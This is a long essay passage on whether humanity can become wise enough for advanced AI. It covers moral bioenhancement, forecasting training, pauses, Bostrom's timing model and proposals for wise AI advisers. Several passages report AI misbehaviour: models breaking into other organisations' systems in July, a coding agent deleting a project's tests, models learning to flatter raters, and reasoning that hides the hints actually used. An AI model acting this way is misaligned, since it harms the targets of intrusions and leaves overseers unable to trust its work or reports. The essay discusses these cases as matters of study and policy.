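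Other uses have spread fast. The forecaster Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026) and found that nearly half used AI every day. But even these scientists fit the theory fairly well. About 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, because AI helps them think of experiments faster than they can carry them out.

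Anthropic is the most important case, because its staff adopt new models before anyone else. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that the company's progress had only doubled. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a gap this large if other steps in the work were holding progress back. Still, a doubling within about a year is much faster than the gains factories made from electricity.

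Their argument is strongest for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or bad medical decisions. The July break-ins required no such adoption, since the models got into other organisations' systems from inside the companies that built them. Anthropic's acceleration also comes from models it has not released. For dangers like these, regulators' time to prepare depends on how fast a few companies work and how much they disclose, and slow adoption elsewhere does not extend it.

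## Slowing the technology or improving people and institutions first

If slow adoption will not give regulators enough time to prepare for advanced AI, people could try to become wiser sooner or delay the technology until they are wiser. Russell imagined giving the world's rulers injections to make them benevolent, and some philosophers have since seriously proposed something similar. Psychologists have tried to teach good judgement, and governments have set up offices to represent future generations.

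### Making people more moral by biological means

In a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to make people behave better. They expanded on the idea in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) start from the claim that doing great harm is easier than doing great good. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, they point out, but few drivers ever get the chance to save that many, because people must be in danger before anyone can rescue them. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed.

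Science also gives the means of destruction to more and more people. In the middle of the twentieth century a few states could destroy the world, and Persson and Savulescu think that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century. Even if hardly anyone wants to, a population of billions will include some who do.

For most of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu think human morality still fits those conditions, so people care about relatives and neighbours but much less about strangers and later generations. Education can teach people what is right, but it does not make them want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu think this may be why there has been so little moral progress since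 Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with technological progress.

The British bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the first claim absurd. He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner and probably saved the 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are rare, and they seem right. But they mention that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands every day, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing harm. That suggests a society can live with the imbalance without changing anyone's biology.

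Moral bioenhancement is also poorly suited to the danger from a few destructive people. If 8,000 people would use an easy bomb like the one Bostrom imagined, a treatment that worked on 99% of people would still leave 80 of them, and probably more, since the most dangerous people would be the most likely to avoid it. Moral bioenhancement might help more with problems such as climate change, which depend on how much the average voter cares about strangers. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes *Unfit for the Future* as predicting that, as things stand, democracy will fail in the face of such threats.

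### Whether a person could still choose to do wrong

Harris objects mainly to the loss of freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks an act is virtuous only if the person could have done otherwise, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue along with vice.

Harris also doubts that a drug could target the right emotions. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a torturer would be a worse person for it. Prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and he credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing racism over the past century.

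Persson and Savulescu answer that people who always try to do right are no less free than people who sometimes fail. If everything we do has prior causes, a treatment only changes which causes affect us. If our choices have no such causes, no treatment could fully control them, so we would remain free.

This is a good answer for a treatment that people choose, but a weaker one for a compulsory treatment, and the 2008 paper held that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory". The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this point in *Better living through chemistry* using Persson and Savulescu's own thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that steps in only when somebody is about to do something atrocious. Sparrow thinks even people who never trigger the machine would be less free, because whoever controls it would have power over them. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and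 Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. Prisons and police also restrict people to protect victims, but citizens can vote to change the criminal law, and they would need some similar control over the machine.

### What drugs have done to moral behaviour

No existing drug comes close to what the proposal requires. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. The volunteers then made 172 choices between earning more money and preventing mildly painful electric shocks to themselves or to an anonymous stranger.

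| Money given up to prevent one shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| To oneself | 35p | 60p |
| To a stranger | 44p | 73p |

People on citalopram cared more about both the stranger's pain and their own. The drug seems to have made them more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, without making them less selfish. In a second group of 86 volunteers, levodopa, which raises dopamine, led people to deliver about ten more shocks to the stranger over the whole experiment.

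Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once looked more promising. A famous 2005 paper in *Nature* reported that a nasal spray of it made people more trusting. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) report in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that six studies had failed to reproduce the result by 2015. They add that a large preregistered study in 2020, which the original paper's senior author helped plan, concluded that nobody could still endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

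Other effects of oxytocin depend on whom a person is dealing with. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which 60 men could lie about their success at predicting coin tosses to earn money for their group, and those who had taken oxytocin lied more. Persson and Savulescu consider such loyalty to a small group part of the problem. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a newer trial with 180 adults, in which the hormone increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made people less willing to harm someone for a greater good. Whether that is an improvement depends on the case, since an official who imposes a quarantine has to harm some people to protect others.

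Persson and Savulescu admit that effective methods of moral enhancement are not close and may come too late. Research has since moved on to other substances. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025), which Savulescu co-wrote, sets out a plan to review the ethical arguments about psychedelic drugs. Few people may want such treatments anyway. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who defends moral enhancement, cites a survey in which kindness and empathy were the traits people were least willing to enhance, out of 19.

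### Teaching wise reasoning and forecasting

Training is less dramatic, but there is better evidence that it works. Grossmann and Kross found that people reason more wisely about their own troubles when they picture them from outside. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann and colleagues tested whether practice could make this a habit. Canadian adults wrote every day for a month about the most significant thing that had happened to them, some in the first person and others in the third person.

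By the end, the people writing in the third person reasoned more wisely about conflicts than they had before. A second, week-long experiment with Americans and Canadians had a similar result and included a group given no instruction about pronouns. The two experiments, which involved 555 people in total, tested them around the end of the training, so they cannot show how long the habit lasts. The conflicts were also everyday ones with friends, relatives or colleagues.

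Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against what happens. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. The organisers gave a randomly chosen group less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training reduced error scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years, compared with untrained forecasters. The benefit lasted through a tournament season of several months. A 10% reduction is roughly equivalent to raising the estimated chance of an event that later happens from 55% to 57%.

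That is a good result for an hour's work. But the questions usually had answers within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments, about much longer-term risks. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI. They gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July of that year.

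Neither kind of training tests what people would do with real power, and wiser executives would still face pressure from rivals. Training is cheap enough to be worth giving to officials and company boards anyway, but the gap between human judgement and the power of AI widens every year, and training is unlikely to close it.

### Institutions that speak for the future

Thorstad expects elections to keep governments short-sighted. One way round this is to let a small group of ordinary citizens, who don't have to win an election, study a question at length. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 people, chosen to reflect the population, to consider the country's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017 a majority recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

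Such a body can easily lose its influence, as happened in France. In 2019 and 2020 a convention of 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and when the members met again in 2021, they rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Decision-making bodies contain only living people, but asking some members to speak for future generations may help. In an experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, published in 2017, small groups in Japan could take more money for themselves at the expense of the groups that came after them. Only 28% of groups chose the option that was fairer to their successors, but 60% did when one member was assigned to represent future people. The stakes were small, but the change was easy to make and did not require anyone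 to become a better person.

Some countries have given this job to an official.

| Country | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001 | Could demand information and ask for time to examine bills | Parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006 |
| Hungary, 2008 | Could investigate environmental complaints | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
| Wales, 2016 | Can advise and review public bodies, but not overrule them | Still exists |

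The Welsh commissioner opposed a motorway costing more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so the commissioner's influence is uncertain. The Israeli office could delay legislation, and politicians let it lapse after one term. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an institution strong enough to restrain politicians needs protection from them.

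### Building protection before danger

Several other proposals would allow more time for these slow improvements. The least restrictive is Bostrom's idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, now usually called differential technological development. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues divided these protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer (such as better locks on a laboratory), those that defend against it (such as a vaccine), and those that replace it (such as a harmless substitute for CFCs).

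The policy requires less agreement than a ban, since a single government or charity can pay for vaccines without anyone's permission. But funders have to guess correctly what an invention will do. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on training AI with human feedback partly to make it follow people's intentions. The method made AI systems safer to use and much more profitable to build. It helped turn a language model that was hard to use into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

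### What a pause would cost

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty to halt development, with no end date. They also hope humanity will eventually build superintelligence, so they suggest combining the pause with human enhancement, by genetically engineering a team of geniuses to help do so safely.

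In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks this is more accurate than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because roulette players could simply stop playing. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

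Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

But people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research saves more people than die that year for lack of the cure. His formula gives the following waiting times.

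| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages at the top are shares of the remaining risk. In the model, the best waiting time is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done. It is also short when safety hardly improves, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety. This weakens the case for waiting until people are wiser. An hour of forecasting lessons improves people's scores by about a tenth, but this is a one-time gain. If growing wisdom reduced the danger by only 1% a year, waiting for it would be worthwhile in the model only when the danger was extreme.

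Under the model, if safety improves by 10% a year, it is best to launch as soon as the chance of killing everyone falls to 19%. That figure depends on the assumption that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives the right average lifetime but far too many deaths in the near future. By Bostrom's own count of daily deaths, fewer than one person in 100 dies each year. With the real rate, the same reasoning would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 6%, although this threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged.

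Bostrom's more detailed models also allow for people who prefer benefits sooner, dislike gambling with their lives, or can test the system. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

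Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also values future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made survival more likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from haste than a younger person, by Bostrom's reasoning. Bostrom says in a discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its viewpoint on its own, but considers it one part of a more plausible one.

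### How a pause could go wrong

A pause can also fail to make AI safer. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may continue in secret or under military control. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance more suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom lists many such failures and considers many of them plausible, though he grants that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money to safety research.

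Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, so it would be short. A government ban could last longer, though it might exempt the armed forces. A worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue, and for the same reason it might become permanent. If American and Chinese projects were level, Bostrom thinks the two countries might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

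Ord is more hopeful about a lasting agreement. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because once existing systems displayed the danger, people would no longer have to imagine it. His argument works only if AI improves gradually. Cohen thought nuclear states learned through fear in a similar way, but with AI the warning would have to come before anyone had the most dangerous system.

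### The long reflection

Ord also proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. People would then begin a "long reflection", in which they work out what future they want before doing anything irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. They would try to achieve that future only after this reflection.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill explains why people should reflect on moral questions before settling other planets. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and caring deeply about ethics. People today are probably making moral mistakes just as bad, he argues, and if they settle other planets now they will take those mistakes with them. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, which would be a very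 short time for a civilisation that might last billions of years. AI systems could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgements to people, at least at first.

The economist Robin Hanson attacks the plan in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argues that millions of small choices about work, families and technology add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo, so a few treaties could not prevent irreversible change. Stopping all these choices for centuries would take what amounts to a world government, far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war requires. Generations would grow up thinking endless discussion was normal and right, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

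Ord wants much less than this, only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. He warns that a single world state could become a permanent tyranny. Hanson's objection is strong against a society that freezes everything, but weaker against one that postpones a short list of drastic steps.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, notes that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one dominant power, and creating either would be the kind of momentous decision that people were supposed to postpone until after the long reflection. The plan cannot help with the present danger, because humanity would need much of the wisdom it lacks before the reflection could start.

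### Who would judge that humanity is ready

All these remedies assume that somebody can tell when people have become wise enough. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) raises this problem for bioenhancement, arguing that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, flawed people would design the programme and decide whom to treat. Russell had noticed the same problem with his physiologists. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, also lists among the standard objections that people may never agree on what moral improvement is.

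No obvious sign would show that people and institutions had improved enough. A country full of people who did well on psychologists' wisdom tests could still have reckless institutions. A long period without disaster proves little, because people would need about 3,000 such years to be 95% sure from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 0.1%. It would be just as hard to tell when a long reflection was finished. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that where people end up depends on what they happen to learn first, so two honest attempts could reach opposite conclusions and each seem complete.

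Tests of a particular AI system are more practical, but they are weak too. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 20% of the time. It would pass four in a row about 41% of the time, compared with about 66% for a system with a 10% risk, so four passes would hardly help anyone tell the two apart. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

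It is easier to recognise that institutions are not ready than to judge whether people are wise. Institutions are not ready if, for example, inspectors cannot find out what a company is training, or no one has the authority to stop it. A government could require this access and authority to be in place before companies build more powerful systems. These safeguards would make mistakes easier to catch, though they would not prove that humanity was wise.

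Critics call this approach paternalistic, because a few people who consider themselves wise would hold back or remodel everyone else for their own good. The charge fits compulsory moral enhancement well. Sparrow argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that such a programme would have to cover all of society to work, and that it would strain people's relations as political equals. The charge fits a pause less well, because a rule that stops a company from endangering its neighbours mainly protects the neighbours, much as building regulations do. Yet a pause would also delay possible benefits for people who never asked for protection, above all the old and the sick, who by Bostrom's reasoning should want superintelligence soonest. They cannot accept the risk for themselves alone, as a heart patient can with an operation, because building superintelligence would expose everyone to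 it.

The democratic reply is that the people who bear the risk should decide, whether or not experts consider them wise. Going ahead without a pause is also a decision, and a handful of companies are now making it for everybody. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, and voters can judge badly, as the survey about bombing Iran showed. But a democracy can reverse its decisions, and it doesn't have to find a wise person to put in charge. However, it has no good way to include people outside its borders. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos, who cannot vote in American elections.

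## Using AI to supply the missing judgement

Most of these remedies require people to become wiser, or to wait until they are, before building more powerful AI. Some researchers think the order could be reversed, because if AI can help people judge better, they may need more capable AI to become wise enough to handle it.

### The argument for capability first

Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, where he saw a case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology (machines that can build things atom by atom). A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from misused nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would be little help against a hostile superintelligence.

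Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%. But this assumes that superintelligence would be just as dangerous if it came later. If people used the extra time to reduce its risk to below about 11%, their chance of survival would be better with nanotechnology first. Bostrom accepted that a delay would give researchers longer to work out how to control a superintelligence.

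His argument leaves open how people would get the judgement to build a safe superintelligence in the first place. A more modest version relies on weaker AI systems to advise people along the way. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, argued that people make wiser choices when they have deep and wise thinking to draw on, and that AI is likely to do more and more kinds of thinking.

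*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three groups of useful tools. One would help people make sense of fast-changing situations, another would deal with particular dangers, and the third would help rivals cooperate, for instance by negotiating automatically between companies or countries that want an alternative to racing. A good automated negotiator could reduce the danger without making anyone wiser, because it would change what each side could expect from the other.

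In a passage quoted by Dougherty (2025) in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, Forethought says safety methods might keep up with AI if researchers automate safety work early enough relative to capabilities work. The proposal therefore depends on somebody choosing to use AI for safety first, even though using it to build stronger AI may pay better.

It is also unclear how capable a good adviser needs to be. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong points out that the wisest people are not all exceptionally clever, so fairly weak models might be enough. Leong concedes that weak models seemed less likely to be enough after OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. But the models of December 2026 are much more capable than o1. If they can already give useful advice, the argument supports using them that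 way and gives little reason to hurry towards stronger ones.

Wei Dai, who also commented on Thorstad's paper, has long worried that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. By philosophy he means work on confusing questions that have no agreed method for answering them, such as what is valuable. A philosophical debate can go on indefinitely, because a new objection may always overturn the current answer. In a 2024 post on LessWrong, he compared AI's future philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which often had the wrong number of fingers even when the rest of the picture looked fine. But few people can spot a subtle mistake in ethics as easily as they can count fingers. If Wei Dai is right, more capable AI would widen the wisdom gap, because people would get new powers faster than good advice about how to use them.

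### Ways to build a wise adviser

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. It attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Leong, whose *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four methods, won one of the top prizes.

| Method | What developers supply | What the model produces | Main weakness, according to Leong |
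|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Writings and answers from people they consider wise | What each person would probably say | The wisest people may not agree to take part |
| Direct training | Examples of advice and people's ratings of it | Advice that raters approve of | The model may learn to flatter or mislead the raters |
| Principles | A theory of what wisdom is | Advice that follows the theory | Nobody is likely to complete the theory in time |
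| Scattergun | A fixed collection of sayings and anecdotes | The ones that seem most relevant | The sayings may not fit together or suit the case |

Leong prefers imitation, in which developers would train a separate model on each wise person, then let several of the models discuss a question. Keeping the models separate preserves each person's way of thinking. An investor and a monk may both give excellent advice, but someone who mixed their principles could end up with a life neither would recommend. Leong calls these assessments "hot-takes" and reports no experiments. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, found the comparison useful but was not convinced that imitation is the best method.

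In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues concentrate on metacognition, a part of wisdom that they think AI particularly lacks. They distinguish strategies for solving a problem from metacognitive strategies, which are used to choose among them. A leading heart specialist, for example, might know the rules "trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more". She shows metacognition when she realises that a junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does, and asks him. Current models have some of this ability, but they often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge how strong their evidence is.

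Johnson and colleagues suggest giving a model difficult cases and asking for both a strategy, such as getting a second opinion, and an answer. Developers would reward it only if both were right. They could instead train the model first to recognise when it should be humble, and then to act accordingly. They could also add checkpoints where the model stops and looks for outside confirmation if its confidence falls too low. The article is an opinion piece, and Johnson and colleagues test none of these ideas. They also acknowledge that training might never be enough, and that developers might have to change how the models are built.

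Chang would put the judgement in a separate layer above the system that pursues goals. The layer takes in an objective, U, and first rewrites it as

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

H is the time span, R the interests and I the irreversible losses that Chang wants a system to settle before it acts. The layer then checks whether the new objective is acceptable, for instance whether it involves deceiving people. It can forward the revised objective, choose a temporary, reversible action, refer the question to a human, or refuse. The coding agent that deleted a project's tests in Chang's earlier example might instead move them to another folder and ask before deleting them.

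Chang does not say how to calculate T, and he tests the design only by thinking through cases such as a surgeon's operation and an employee who exposes fraud. Somebody also has to set H, R and I, and deciding how much people in other countries or future centuries should count requires the judgement that the layer is supposed to supply.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, did run a small experiment. They want AI to follow four principles from Buddhism:

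- mindfulness, or watching one's own thinking
- emptiness, or holding goals and beliefs lightly
- non-duality, or not seeing oneself as sharply separate from others
- boundless care for all beings

The paper proposes training models on these principles, but its experiment only added them to the instructions. GPT-4o received 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark designed to provoke harmful replies, either unchanged or with one of six contemplative instructions. Another AI model scored the replies on seven criteria. Most of the instructions made the replies significantly safer.

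The baseline requests had no extra instruction, so any reminder to stop and think might have worked as well. The benchmark also measures safety, which is a much lower standard than wisdom, since a model can refuse to help somebody hurt himself and still give a government terrible advice about a treaty.

Koon would use AI to prompt the user instead. The user enters a decision, and developers supply reference material such as a textbook on ethics or critical thinking. The tool responds with questions, likely long-term effects and the views of people whom the decision would affect. An investment tool could show a company's effect on human rights next to its profits, and a meeting tool could alert a committee when its discussion departs from its stated values. Koon notes that courses in critical thinking have had moderate or inconsistent results, partly because students learn the skills years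 before they need them and struggle to apply them to new problems. A tool could help at the moment of decision, but Koon describes no trial of such a tool.

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, who won a smaller prize in the AI Impacts competition, suggest a similar adviser for governments. It would answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. At first it would mostly summarise what human experts think. Later it might steer the experts' discussion, and eventually replace much of it. Officials would then have few independent people left to ask whether the AI was right.

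### Advice that only sounds wise

Developers can train AI to do mathematics by letting it attempt a huge number of proofs and rewarding the valid ones. They identify these with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. No such program exists for good judgement. People may need decades to find out whether a policy was wise, and a sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Developers therefore rely on people or other AI models to rate the AI's advice, and the AI learns to give whatever advice the raters like.

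Suppose a rater's score is the quality of the advice plus its polish, meaning how wise it sounds. Quality and polish are unrelated, but polish varies twice as much from one answer to the next. If a developer generates 100 answers and picks the highest-scoring one, that answer will on average score about 5.6 points above a typical answer, where one point is the standard deviation of quality. Only 1.1 of those points come from quality, and the other 4.5 come from polish. If the rater had scored quality alone, the chosen answer would on average have been 2.5 points better in quality than a typical one.

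In this example, choosing by ratings still improves the advice. But the advice seems to improve five times as much as it really does, so people may trust it more than they should. If the most appealing advice also tends to be much worse, choosing by ratings can give worse advice than choosing at random. Flattery may have this effect, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly.

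Johnson and colleagues recognise the problem, warning that an answer may please a human judge "for the wrong reasons". They want developers to reward good reasoning as well as good answers, but a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions and measured how often models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A developer who rewarded signs of humility could get a model that writes humble sentences without changing what it does.

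Tests of wisdom have the same weakness. Chang observes that intelligence has benchmarks, while wisdom has at best evidence from individual cases. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with the wisdom tests that psychologists give to people. Researchers would have to write new versions, because the published ones are probably in the models' training data. The new tests should also cover situations an AI agent might itself face, such as deciding whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Other AI models could score the answers if their scores agreed with those of human raters.

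A high score on the Berlin test would still be hard to interpret, because a language model can easily learn to mention the things that earn marks, such as uncertainty and other people's values. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace real-world experience, and they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

Developers can check some parts of judgement. They can compare a model's forecasts with what happens, though only for events that happen soon enough to be checked. Gabriel Recchia, another prizewinner in the AI Impacts competition, proposes collecting examples that would teach and test skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. With Leong's imitation method, developers ask whether a particular person would say something instead of whether it is wise. They can find out by asking that person, or by checking the model against some of the person's writings that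 they left out of its training.

Another method is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge, hoping each will expose the other's mistakes. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. This is encouraging, because people will have to judge advice from systems that know more than they do. But the debaters could quote from a text that contained the right answer, and no such text exists for questions like how much to sacrifice for future generations.

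Oscar Delaney, another prizewinner, concludes that developers should not try to make AI wise. He thinks of wisdom as intuition, which people have to take on faith, and would prefer AI that reasons carefully in steps a human can check. Rudolf Laine, who won first prize, also connects wisdom with knowledge that is hard to spell out. He argues that much of wisdom is the stored results of past experience, such as a craft tradition, which become less useful when the world changes quickly.

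David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, replies that following a tradition is wise only when people understand why it deserves their trust. His reply also answers Delaney, because a system can openly display the habits of knowing the limits of its evidence and considering other points of view. Developers therefore do not have to choose between wisdom and reasons that people can check.

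Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an attempt to build wise AI might fail. They say the attempt would be riskier than stopping all AI progress, but think it is clearly better than making models more capable without trying to make them wise. That comparison leaves out the effect of trust. People would trust a wise-sounding system, and would have less reason to check it than a model they know is unwise.

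### Choosing an adviser without already being wise

People with poor judgement may choose a poor adviser. A president who enjoys praise could pick the AI system that praises him, and a company that wants to move fast could train its adviser on people who always favoured speed. This objection applies to every method in Leong's table, because somebody has to choose the wise people, the raters, the theory or the sayings.

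Leong answers that people need only a reasonable start. The first advisers could point out whom their makers had overlooked and help choose better advisers, which could lead to a "wisdom explosion", similar to an intelligence explosion but involving people and organisations as well as AI. Leong thinks getting started depends more on being free from rigid ideology than on being wise. Leong also expects that different groups of wise people would make similar recommendations, but nobody has shown this, and *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives reasons to think the starting point matters.

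Whether the process improves anything depends on how well people recognise a better adviser. Suppose they replace their adviser 20 times, and each new one is either a step better or a step worse than the last. If they choose the better candidate 60% of the time, they can expect to finish four steps ahead. If flattery reduces that to 45%, they can expect to finish two steps behind.

The best reply to the circularity objection is that people can often recognise good judgement they could not have produced themselves. Patients who cannot diagnose their own illnesses can still find out how a surgeon's earlier patients did. An AI adviser could build a similar record of forecasts and warnings that proved correct. People could also consult several advisers from different developers and look more closely wherever they disagreed. These methods reduce the wisdom people need at the start, but they work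 best for questions of fact, and an adviser with an excellent record of predicting elections and epidemics might still have bad values.

### Whether powerful people would listen

See and colleagues' experiments suggest that power makes people discount advice. If so, the people whose mistakes matter most may benefit least from a wise AI. Leong admits that reckless people may ignore even a system that shows them what they should be asking.

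Leong hopes that some irresponsible people would see their own foolishness once they had a wise AI adviser, and might even hand it over to somebody more responsible. That seems optimistic, because people who dislike advice have little reason to get such an adviser and can easily replace one that annoys them. Leong also suggests that responsible people could use AI to find honest ways to persuade irresponsible people.

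One advantage of an AI adviser over human subordinates is that it has no job to lose and so no personal reason to hide bad news. Its developer might still train it to please important customers. But a government could require its AI advisers to meet the same standard of frankness whoever was in office, and outsiders could test whether they did.

Institutions can also make it awkward to ignore advice. In Britain, the most senior official in a government department can refuse to go ahead with a spending plan they think is bad value for money unless the minister orders it in writing. The government normally publishes the order, so Parliament and the press can see that the minister overruled the official. A similar rule could require the head of an AI company to answer its adviser's objections in writing before releasing a dangerous model. This would give directors, regulators and courts something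 to act on, though it would not make the head of the company any more open-minded.

Those other people could also use better advice. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes tools that would give many people and organisations a more accurate view of their situation. A leader who ignores a warning is less dangerous if legislators and voters have understood it. Giving many people these tools may be the best answer to the uptake objection, although it helps least in a crisis when one person must decide within minutes.

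### Who answers for the decision

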